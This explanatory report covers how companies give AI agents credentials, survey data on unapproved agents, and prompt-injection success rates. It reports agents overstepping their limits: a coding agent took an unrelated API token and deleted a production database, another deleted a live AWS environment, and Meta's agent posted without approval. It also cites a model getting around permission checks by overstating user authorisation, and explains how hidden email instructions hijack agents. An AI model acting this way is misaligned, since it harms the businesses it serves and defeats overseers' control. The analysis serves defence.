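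Some agents need both arrangements. Invoice-matcher uses its own identity at night, but when the administrator asks it the next morning why it queried an invoice, it should tell her only what she is allowed to see. Few companies seem to have settled on a rule. When Baron asked how organisations usually determined an agent's access, 23% said by the permissions of the person making the request, 18% by the agent's own permissions and 25% by predefined rules, while 11% relied on a shared account.

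Letting an agent log in as the employee is convenient but has few other advantages. It may be the only option with an old system that recognises only user accounts, and many programmers run coding agents this way on their laptops. NIST accepts that people will keep running agents on their own computers, but warns that these agents can do anything the user is allowed to do and are hard to list in a central registry. It suggests running them in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can execute commands without reaching the user's other files.

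### Products for managing agents

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID extends the system that many companies already use for employees' logins. According to Microsoft's documentation, a company creates a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent, and then creates any number of agent identities from it. The blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for the agents, which have no passwords of their own. Microsoft separates the sponsor, who is responsible for an agent's purpose, from the owner, who handles its technical settings. An agent can act as itself or on behalf of a user, and it can have a user-style account where a system requires one, for example to have a mailbox.

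Amazon's AgentCore Identity focuses more on the credentials an agent needs for other companies' services. Each agent gets a workload identity. When an employee lets the agent use, say, her online calendar, Amazon stores the resulting token in a vault and ties it to that employee and that agent. Other agents cannot retrieve the token, nor can the same agent when it is working for someone else. This is a practical way to keep each person's access separate when one assistant serves 200 people, but it depends on the company correctly telling Amazon which employee is asking.

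Other products restrict the agent in the environment where it runs. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines software controls on a running agent with optional monitoring in hardware.

Few agents stay within one vendor's products. Invoice-matcher might run on Amazon's servers, read an inbox at Microsoft and query a courier that supports neither company's system, so it would still use an API key for the courier. Okta's guide for buyers advises asking each vendor whether its product hands over cleanly to another system where its own coverage ends, or leaves a gap. Okta sells a competing product, but the question is a good one.

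### NIST's project

The US standards agency, NIST, wants to give companies a tested design they can copy. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The center's engineers would build example systems from commercial products in their own laboratories and publish a practice guide explaining how they did it.

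The paper consists largely of questions, and several of them have no agreed answer:

- Which details belong in an agent's identity, and should they stay fixed or change with each task?
- How can a company apply least privilege when it cannot fully predict what an agent will need to do?
- How can an agent prove that it has authority for a specific action, and convey what it intends?
- How can a company tie an agent's action back to a person's authorisation, in a record that nobody can alter?
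- When an agent combines data from several sources, who may see the result?

An agent can combine files that a user is allowed to see and reveal something the user may have no right to know. For example, an administrator might have access to the building's entry times and the staff rota. An agent that compared the two could tell her who had been off sick. Checking her permission for each file would not prevent this.

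Booth and colleagues list existing standards that might help, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM. SCIM is a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems, so it might let a company remove an agent such as invoice-matcher from all of them in one step. Booth and colleagues limit the first stage to agents inside an enterprise, such as office assistants, security tools and software development agents. They leave cases involving outside agents, such as a shop identifying whose agent is at its checkout, to a later stage.

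The comment period closed on 2 April, and the paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November. In its response, the identity company Spruce Systems (2026) proposed attaching an agent's identity and capabilities to the environment it runs in, much as companies already allot storage and network access. In its August post, which drew on the comments, the agency argued that companies should start from the standards they already have. 1Password, which sells password and access software, puts more emphasis on change and wants authorisation that adapts in real time to an agent's behaviour. These views are partly compatible. Existing standards can provide narrow, short-lived permissions, but they don't specify when an agent's behaviour has become unusual enough to withdraw them.

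NIST has since published several pieces of the work. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse on 15 September, and Booth (2026) published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, in October. The practice guide does not yet exist. In mid-November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments" ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the term the page now uses in place of AI). The centre has released a summary of the responses and now takes comments continuously. Galluzzo calls the project "planned" in the notice.

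The US government has the same problem. In August, intelligence official Doug Cossa said it had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### What the surveys show

Baron's survey is the most detailed account of how companies give their agents credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance ran it online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity management for AI agents, paid for it and helped write the questions.

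| How agents' identities appear when they act | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to 174% because respondents could choose several answers. So 43% of organisations use shared accounts for at least some of their agents, which doesn't mean that 43% of agents use them. A company with one old script on a shared account and 500 well-managed agents counts the same as a company where everything shares a login.

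The survey's best-known figure, 68%, is the share of respondents who did not say they could distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly", so it includes those who could do so fairly well. The Cloud Security Alliance press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), takes its headline from this figure. The survey also found that 69% agreed they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it. Both figures can be true if tracing takes an investigation, but the second makes the first look less alarming. The press release also states that 85% of organisations use agents in production, which can't be right because 18% of respondents reported using none.

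A third of respondents did not know how often their organisation changed its agents' credentials, and 9% said rarely or never. Only 20% reported continuous or per-use replacement, which systems like SPIFFE are meant to provide. Some of those who didn't know may work in another team, but responsibility for agents' access also varied. Security teams were in charge at 28% of organisations, developers at 21%, IT at 19% and identity management specialists at 9%. At another 9%, no one was clearly in charge.

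Companies take some of these shortcuts to save time. Setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent took four days or more at 27% of organisations, whereas a programmer preparing a demonstration can copy an existing key in a minute. NIST likewise describes long-lived keys as often the fastest way to get a first version working. This becomes a problem when a company puts the demonstration into regular use without replacing the key.

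An earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey for the identity company Strata covered 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. It found that 44% used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 21% kept a real-time inventory of their agents. The 44% combines current use with plans, so it doesn't show whether practices had improved by January.

Both sponsors sell remedies for the problems these surveys describe, so they gain if the problems look large. This matters most where respondents were asked to agree with a statement, as when 74% in Baron's survey agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. But respondents may also make their own firms sound more orderly than they are. They may have meant different things by "agent", too. The most common kind in Baron's survey was for task automation, which one company might take to mean an AI system and another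 a scheduled script, and 63% agreed that teams in their own organisation described agents inconsistently. Even a random sample of 228 responses would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and an online survey of professionals is not a random sample.

The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the general picture is probably right. NIST has no identity product to sell, and its August post describes people giving their own and their employers' credentials to agents as a common pattern. NIST drew partly on vendors' comments, so its account is not fully independent of the surveys. None of these sources shows how much work agents do on borrowed accounts, or how many agents a typical company has. Most companies in the Strata survey would have had trouble counting their agents because they lacked an up-to-date inventory.

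## How much do agents already act without an organisation's approval?

Nobody has measured how much of what AI agents do at work lacks the employer's approval. In a January 2026 survey of IT and security staff, most said their organisations had found agents they hadn't known about, so unapproved agents are probably common. Records from the companies that make agents suggest that sending messages and spending money are a small share of what agents do, but these companies can't tell whether the user's employer would have approved the agents' actions.

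### Connecting an agent without asking

An employee with a work account can often connect an agent to it without buying anything or opening a new account. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) lists three ways for ChatGPT to reach a person's Google Drive: a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the person's Google login, or a tool that runs code with an API token. Each takes a few minutes to set up.

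The office administrator might add an agent to Chrome as an extension. It can reach the accounting system and her work email once she logs in to them. If her company manages its employees' browsers, IT can list the extensions in them, block all but an approved few, or keep extensions from running on particular sites, such as the payroll system. Those settings don't cover a separate AI browser or a browser on her own laptop. IT has to block the AI browser as a program, and it can deal with the laptop by refusing logins from computers the company doesn't manage.

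She might instead click "Allow" on a consent screen that connects an agent to her work calendar. IT can control this route most easily because the request goes through the company's own Google or Microsoft system. In Google Workspace, IT can see which outside applications employees have connected and can restrict or block each one. Microsoft Entra lets IT stop employees from giving consent themselves and send their requests to a reviewer. If the company lets all employees give consent, she can connect the agent without anyone else's approval.

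API keys, which a programmer can paste into an agent's configuration file, are harder to control. On GitHub, which hosts software projects, a company can require approval for the newer type of personal access token and block the older type, but many services have no such setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stopped in the middle of its work, 12% of the time it was to request missing credentials or access. A programmer who wants the task finished can paste in a key.

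Some employees build agents in software their company provides, so the company has approved the tool, but perhaps nobody has approved the agent. Microsoft says that non-technical employees made many of the agents in Fortune 500 companies, using tools that require little or no programming. Its *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026) warns that agents can inherit permissions and work out of IT's sight.

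### Surveys of unknown agents

The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) is based on an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

The headline slightly overstates the finding that 82% of respondents had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so several times. An agent is no longer unknown once IT has discovered it, and companies that search carefully will find more such agents than companies that never look. The Alliance sees a contradiction between these discoveries and the 68% of respondents who were confident that they could see their agents, but some may have been confident because they had just completed a search.

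An agent that the security team hasn't heard of may still have been approved, for example by a head of department who didn't tell IT. Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation and scripting (51%) and on AI platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Some of the scripts may be programs that other companies wouldn't call agents.

In the same survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year. The press release does not define "incident" or state how many incidents involved unknown agents, so approved agents may have caused many of them. The most common harm was data exposure, at 61%. This is probably 61% of the organisations that had an incident, which would be about 40% of the whole sample.

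Approved agents can also take actions that nobody approved. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of 445 IT and security professionals, surveyed in September and November 2025, said agents had exceeded their intended permissions. An agent can do this without bypassing any control. If IT gave the invoice-matching agent a role that also allowed it to edit suppliers' details, and it "corrected" a supplier's bank account, its credential would permit the change even though the company had never intended it. In the January survey, only 11% of respondents said their organisation automatically blocked an agent that went beyond its scope. Another 38% said it required a person's approval, and 24% said it required a log entry.

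Zenity, another seller of agent security, paid for the survey on exceeded permissions. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, called violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently because only 8% of respondents said that agents never exceeded their permissions. His figure includes the roughly 39% who neither reported a violation nor ruled one out. The survey also found that 54% of organisations had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, but this range doesn't distinguish organisations with one such agent from those with 100.

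The share of respondents reporting incidents was 47% in the autumn survey and 65% in January. The two surveys had different respondents and sponsors, and may have worded the question differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that incidents increased.

According to Microsoft's report, which counts employees instead of companies, 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work. Microsoft sells tools for managing agents, so it has the same interest in the result as the other sponsors. The figure also doesn't distinguish someone who tried an agent once to summarise a document from someone whose agent answers customers every day.

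### What agents do once connected

The best data on how often agents act rather than just read come from Perplexity's Comet browser. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) classified requests from 100,000 people who used Comet's agent between July and October 2025. It counted a request only if the agent took control of the browser or worked in another application, such as email, which excluded ordinary chatbot questions. Many of the remaining requests still only asked the agent to find or summarise something.

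| Where the agent worked | Looking | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Search: 2.8% | Delete or unsubscribe: 1.8%; send: 0.6% |
| Shopping for goods | Search: 6.4% | Add to basket: 1.8%; buy: under 0.5% |
| Flights and transport | Search: 2.6% | Book: 0.3% |
| Professional networking | Search profiles: 1.9% | Send messages or connection requests: 1.1% |
| Job hunting | Search: 2.0% | Complete applications: 2.3% |

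The percentages are shares of all requests to the agent, and one request can include several tasks. About 3% of requests involved sending a message, and at most about 1% involved buying or booking something. These small figures are rough because the software that sorted the requests matched a reference set only 81% of the time at this level of detail. People were much more willing to let the agent complete a job application than pay for a flight.

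Although the study excluded accounts on Perplexity's enterprise service, 30% of the requests to the agent were for professional purposes. Some of these users were presumably self-employed, and some employers may have agreed to the use, so the 30% figure suggests unapproved use but doesn't measure it.

The data do show people using agents without the site owner's approval. LinkedIn was the site for 93% of the professional networking requests, and 31% of those requests asked the agent to send messages or connection requests. LinkedIn's terms prohibited unauthorised bots from doing either.

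It is less clear how often Comet's users approved each step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that Comet, once started, worked without asking for approval, while ChatGPT's agent asked before sensitive operations. However, Perplexity said in its dispute with Amazon that customers had to authorise purchases manually.

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions in which people gave near-identical requests to Computer, Perplexity's later agent, and to Perplexity's search product. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, against 33 seconds for search. Yang reports in a post with the same title that Computer asked for approval in 24.2% of sessions and that users stopped it in 3.7%. It used a connector to an outside service in 7.9% of sessions, but that figure includes sessions in which it only read data, such as a calendar.

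Anthropic's study covers a broader range of agents, because it sampled 998,481 actions by agents that outside developers had built on Anthropic's models. About half the actions were for software engineering. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, which put 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% as coming from agents with a person involved in some way. Claude had limited context and could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones.

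A person can be involved in an agent's actions without their organisation having approved the agent. An employee who connects an agent against company policy and then confirms each of its emails is still a human in the loop. Many users also stop confirming each step as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it proceed without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they were still watching.

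Stein tracked public tools for the Model Context Protocol and estimated that tools for acting, as opposed to reading or analysing, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.8%, because Stein counts editing a file as acting, while Anthropic's figure covers only actions that nobody can undo. Stein also measured use by downloads, which show that someone obtained a tool but not what an agent did with it. The growth came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. An agent with such a tool can use almost any account its user has open, so Stein's trend shows how much more agents could now do.

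No source measures the share of agents' actions at work that lacked the organisation's approval. Agent makers can count actions but don't know each employer's rules, and the surveys rely on answers from security staff rather than counts of what agents did. A researcher would have to collect the actions agents performed at a sample of companies, including those on personal subscriptions, and check each one against what the company had allowed. Personal subscriptions would be the hardest to cover because the employer has no record of them.

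### How fast will unapproved use spread?

People who expect agents to spread quickly argue that agents can skip most integration work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could take on much like a new employee, without rebuilding its systems. An agent that uses a worker's own logins needs even less integration, since the company doesn't have to take it on at all. If this is right, unapproved use should spread ahead of official projects and soon include serious work, because the employee already has all the access the agent needs.

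Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that however quickly the models improve, AI can change the economy only as fast as organisations and institutions adapt, which is slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They also warn against judging adoption by the number of people who have tried a tool. In one survey they discuss, about 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If they are right, unapproved use could still be common, but most of it would be shallow, and consequential work would wait until companies had changed their procedures.

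The surveys of unknown agents fit the first prediction, since agents reached many companies before the companies were ready to manage them. The Comet and Anthropic data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better, because people who could have let an agent send, buy or book mostly used it for something else. Anthropic also concludes that users give agents less freedom than the models could handle.

OpenAI's data on Codex, its agent for programming and other computer work, support both sides. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. In June, 17.3% of people using OpenAI's products on an organisation's account had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% of those on personal accounts and almost everyone at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's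 ability mattered, use would be similar among people with the same model. They attribute the differences to factors such as access to files, managers' expectations and arrangements for checking the work. This explanation is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

That comparison is weaker evidence about unapproved use, because personal accounts include people who use ChatGPT for things like recipes and have no work to give an agent. Among the personal users who did adopt Codex, the share who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in under six months. As the fast-adoption view predicts, they didn't need an employer to reorganise anything first.

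So far, access has spread about as fast as the first view predicts, but people have been slower to use agents for payments, messages and other consequential steps, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It is much less certain how long this lag will last. The Comet data are over a year old, the Codex data end in June 2026, and agents have become more capable since. If people held back because agents made mistakes, they may delegate more of these steps as mistakes become rarer, whether or not their employers have written rules.

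### Bans and what they achieve

In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner's reasons included hidden instructions on web pages, credentials lost to phishing sites and expensive mistaken purchases. Gartner also worried that employees would have the browser complete their mandatory cybersecurity training.

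Two months later, several companies banned OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and connects to many services. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) lists Meta among them and gives privacy and unpredictable behaviour as the main concerns. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a WIRED report that an executive at Meta had warned the people under him that they could be fired for running OpenClaw on the laptops they normally used for work. Jason Grad told the 20 employees of the startup he runs to keep it off company hardware and "away from work-linked accounts". Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* reports similar warnings from Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies.

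Grad's rule about accounts was sensible because an agent on an employee's home computer can do as much in her work email as one in the office. A browser ban alone would not cover that agent. The opinion piece *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (Security Boulevard, 2025) broadens this objection, arguing that hidden instructions threaten every kind of agent and that agents with access to company systems are more dangerous than the browser. That is a good reason not to rely on a browser ban, but blocking AI browsers would still remove one of the easiest ways to connect an agent.

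Other companies saw a market in this enthusiasm. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Nvidia had released NemoClaw, a set of services meant to make OpenClaw more secure, and its chief executive was telling every company to have an "OpenClaw strategy". Employees who are given an approved agent have less reason to bring their own, though no study seems to have examined whether they stop doing so.

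There is little evidence on whether bans work, and it concerns AI tools in general rather than agents specifically. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. This suggests that written rules often fail, but it is impossible to tell how much use the bans prevented without knowing how many workers would have used the tools if allowed. The figure also doesn't show how well bans work when IT enforces them through browser and consent settings, which should be more effective on accounts and computers the company controls. A ban that relies on employees to obey it may even leave IT knowing less, because an employee who is hiding an agent is unlikely to report that it sent a customer the wrong file.

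## What has gone wrong when agents held valid credentials?

An agent with a valid credential can do serious damage without breaking into anything. In December 2025, according to the Financial Times, an agent at Amazon deleted a working system using an engineer's permissions. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the customer database with a key it had found in a file. At Meta in March 2026, an agent only posted bad advice, and an employee made the harmful change. None of these incidents involved an attacker, but attackers can also get an agent to misuse its user's credentials by planting instructions in something it reads.

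### A deleted environment at Amazon

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a coding agent called Kiro that its own engineers also use. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro change an AWS system in mid-December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report and Amazon's replies.

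According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer in this case was using a role "with broader permissions than expected".

Two approvals could have stopped the agent. AWS would normally have required a second person to approve such a change, but these engineers didn't need one. By default, Kiro also asks its user for authorisation before every action. Amazon's statements don't make clear whether the engineer had turned off these requests or had approved the change without understanding it.

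Kiro reportedly decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the whole setup in which the software runs. That can be a sensible way to repair a test system, but on a live system it interrupts customers' service until the rebuild is finished, in this case for 13 hours.

The disruption was small, affecting AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Amazon said that its storage, computing and database services were unaffected and that no customer had enquired about the interruption.

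Amazon disputes the cause, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It calls AI tools' involvement a coincidence and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. But TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

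Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about a second outage, which Amazon employees linked to another of the company's coding tools, Amazon Q Developer. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had acknowledged this event but said it did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is partly about which division had the outage.

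The two accounts of the December outage are more compatible than they sound. An overly broad role made it possible to delete the environment, and Amazon is right that an engineer could have done the same by hand. But the role doesn't explain why anyone would try. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose to delete the environment, so "coincidence" is a poor description of its part in the outage.

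AWS has since required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. If another agent can be the peer, the review could have the weakness described earlier, where two agents running on the same model make the same mistake.

### A token for web domains at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the software for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, as the company's founder, Jer Crane, calls it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

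The agent looked for another credential and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. The token was for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other action on the account, including deleting customer data.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Crane says the agent's instructions contained explicit safety rules, but the rule it later quoted prohibited irreversible "git commands", which change a project's code and its history. Deleting stored data through Railway is not a git command, so the rule may not have covered what the agent did, though its purpose was clear enough. Railway did not ask for confirmation. Someone who deleted data on its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program using the API did not.

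The agent sent a single command to delete a storage volume. According to its later explanation, it had guessed that the volume belonged only to staging, but it held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and that the backups disappeared too.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Three days after the deletion, he announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The deletion therefore caused a few days of disruption and emergency work, rather than the permanent loss of three months of reservations that he had first feared.

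Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied that users could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. He conceded that the easiest way to create a token produced one with too much access. But the limits he lists for these tokens restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete its data as well as manage its domains. Railway also offers OAuth with more detailed permissions, but designed it for outside applications.

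They also disagree about the backups. Crane said Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. The recovery supports Abdelwahab's account, but Crane had waited over 30 hours without learning whether the data could be recovered.

Some critics said PocketOS had given its agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age. Both are partly right, because PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it but had never decided that the agent should use it.

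The agent's "confession" attracted much of the attention. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." This is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* says that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. An agent facing an angry founder may well produce an apology that fits the accusation. The record of the command and the token is much better evidence, and Crane and Railway agree about both.

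### Bad advice at Meta

In March 2026, an employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The Information first reported this, drawing on internal messages and an incident report.

The agent could post on the forum. Published reports don't identify the account it used or suggest that it could open the sensitive data that was exposed. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach" (*Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*).

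The agent's answer was meant only for the engineer, who had not approved posting it. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), it is unclear whether the engineer intended to post it later.

The agent posted its answer anyway, and the advice was wrong. The employee who followed it set off a chain of events that exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorized engineers for nearly two hours.

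Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that "no user data was mishandled". A source told The Information that there was no evidence anyone had exploited the access, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*.

The main dispute is whether the agent caused the incident. The Information called the agent rogue and said it had acted without approval. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer who followed its advice could have prevented the problem by checking it. Clayton also said the employee knew the answer came from a bot because a notice below the post identified it as one. Engadget reports that Meta's own investigation found further causes, but the article does not specify them.

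Meta's agent acted mainly as an adviser. Its advice didn't affect anyone's access to data until a person used their own credentials to carry it out, so restricting the agent's access to the data would have prevented nothing. But the agent posted its answer without permission, so the engineer had no chance to catch the mistake before a colleague relied on it.

Something similar may have happened at Amazon the same month. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links trouble on Amazon's shopping site to "inaccurate advice" that an agent had taken from an old wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was removed before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was an engineering team's error, which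 Amazon's systems allowed to spread too far.

### The agent, the permission or the organisation

To judge who or what failed, it helps to change one part of each incident and ask whether the harm would still have occurred.

A second reviewer at AWS would have had a good chance of noticing that the plan was to delete a live system. An engineer with the same role might also have deleted it, though probably few would have chosen to. A narrower role would have made the deletion impossible, but Amazon hadn't realised that the role was too broad. A second approval protects against that kind of oversight. The failure was mainly AWS's, because it had a suitable rule and let these changes bypass it. At the time, its leaders wanted 80% of developers to use Kiro every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare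 company Veradigm, told TechTarget that, "AI or not", engineers shouldn't have that much access without peer review.

The agent at PocketOS was much more clearly at fault. The credential mismatch may have been an access control working as intended, but the agent tried to get around it. It could have stopped and asked, as Anthropic's coding agent sometimes does when it lacks a credential. Instead, it took a key from an unrelated file and deleted a volume on a guess, for which a contractor would have no good excuse.

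But the token's broad permissions made this mistake far more harmful. A token that could only manage domains could not have deleted the data. Railway had made the broadest token the easiest to create, and PocketOS had left it in a readable file. Even Railway's chief executive first responded that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", so it is hard to blame Crane for not expecting it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API.

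The agent's behaviour at PocketOS was somewhat in character for the model. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* explains as taking risky actions without first asking permission. Later models still do this occasionally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model getting around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with even rarer ones in which it launched other agents with permission checks turned off, made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, which could still mean dozens per million. OpenAI found its GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or take excessive access.

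At Meta, most of the responsibility lies with people. The agent should not have posted, and its advice was wrong, but bad advice is common on technical forums and the employee could have tested it first. The more serious problem is that one employee acting on one forum post could start a chain of events that exposed so much data. This suggests that the organisation was responsible, but the conclusion is tentative because Meta has not published the other causes it found.

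### The confused deputy

In all three incidents, the agent was working on a task its user had requested. An agent can also be led to use its credentials for someone who has no right to the result. This is called the confused deputy problem, and the earlier example of an agent that deletes firewall logs for an insider is one case.

The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and when one of them gave it the name of the billing file, it overwrote the records. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

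The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permissions and its user's request, and didn't track which one justified writing to a particular file. No one had stolen a credential or bypassed a check.

The person who induces an AI agent to misuse credentials need not be a user. A model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from material it is only supposed to read. Prompt injection exploits this. George Chalhoub, who studies human-computer interaction at University College London, told Fortune (2025) that it "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

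Suppose an office administrator is logged in to her email and asks her browser agent to summarise the morning's messages. One of them, from a stranger, contains hidden instructions for AI software to forward confidential documents. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports a similar example from OpenAI. If the model treats the instructions as part of its task, the agent finds the documents and sends them, even though the stranger never had her password. The mail service receives a valid session cookie and records that the administrator forwarded her own files.

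Established browser security does little to prevent this. Browsers stop one site from reading another site's pages. Sites also defend against cross-site request forgery by requiring a secret value that appears only on their own pages, so a command from a hostile page fails. But an agent opens the mail service's real pages and clicks its real buttons, so its requests contain the secret. It also reads one site and acts on another because that is often what its user wants. Anthropic says that any web page, advertisement or embedded document could contain malicious instructions, and that a browser agent can take many different actions once it follows them.

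The same email would be much less dangerous if she were using a chatbot with no access to her accounts. At worst, the chatbot would write a misleading summary, which she might not believe.

Credentials can also help an attacker plant malicious instructions. In 2025, a malicious prompt turned up in the Amazon Q extension for a popular code editor. AWS, quoted by TechTarget, attributed this to an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token", meaning one with more permissions than it should have had.

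### How often prompt injection succeeds

Developers have made models much harder to manipulate in 2026, at least in tests. The figures below are results that Anthropic published with the models, as reported by VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6 and by The Decoder for the later models.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** (February) | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 0% |
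| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Graphical desktop, one attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Graphical desktop, by the 200th attempt, no extra safeguards | 78.6% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Graphical desktop, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** (May) | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| **Claude Opus 5** (July) | The same Gray Swan test | 2.0% |
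| **Claude Opus 5** | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

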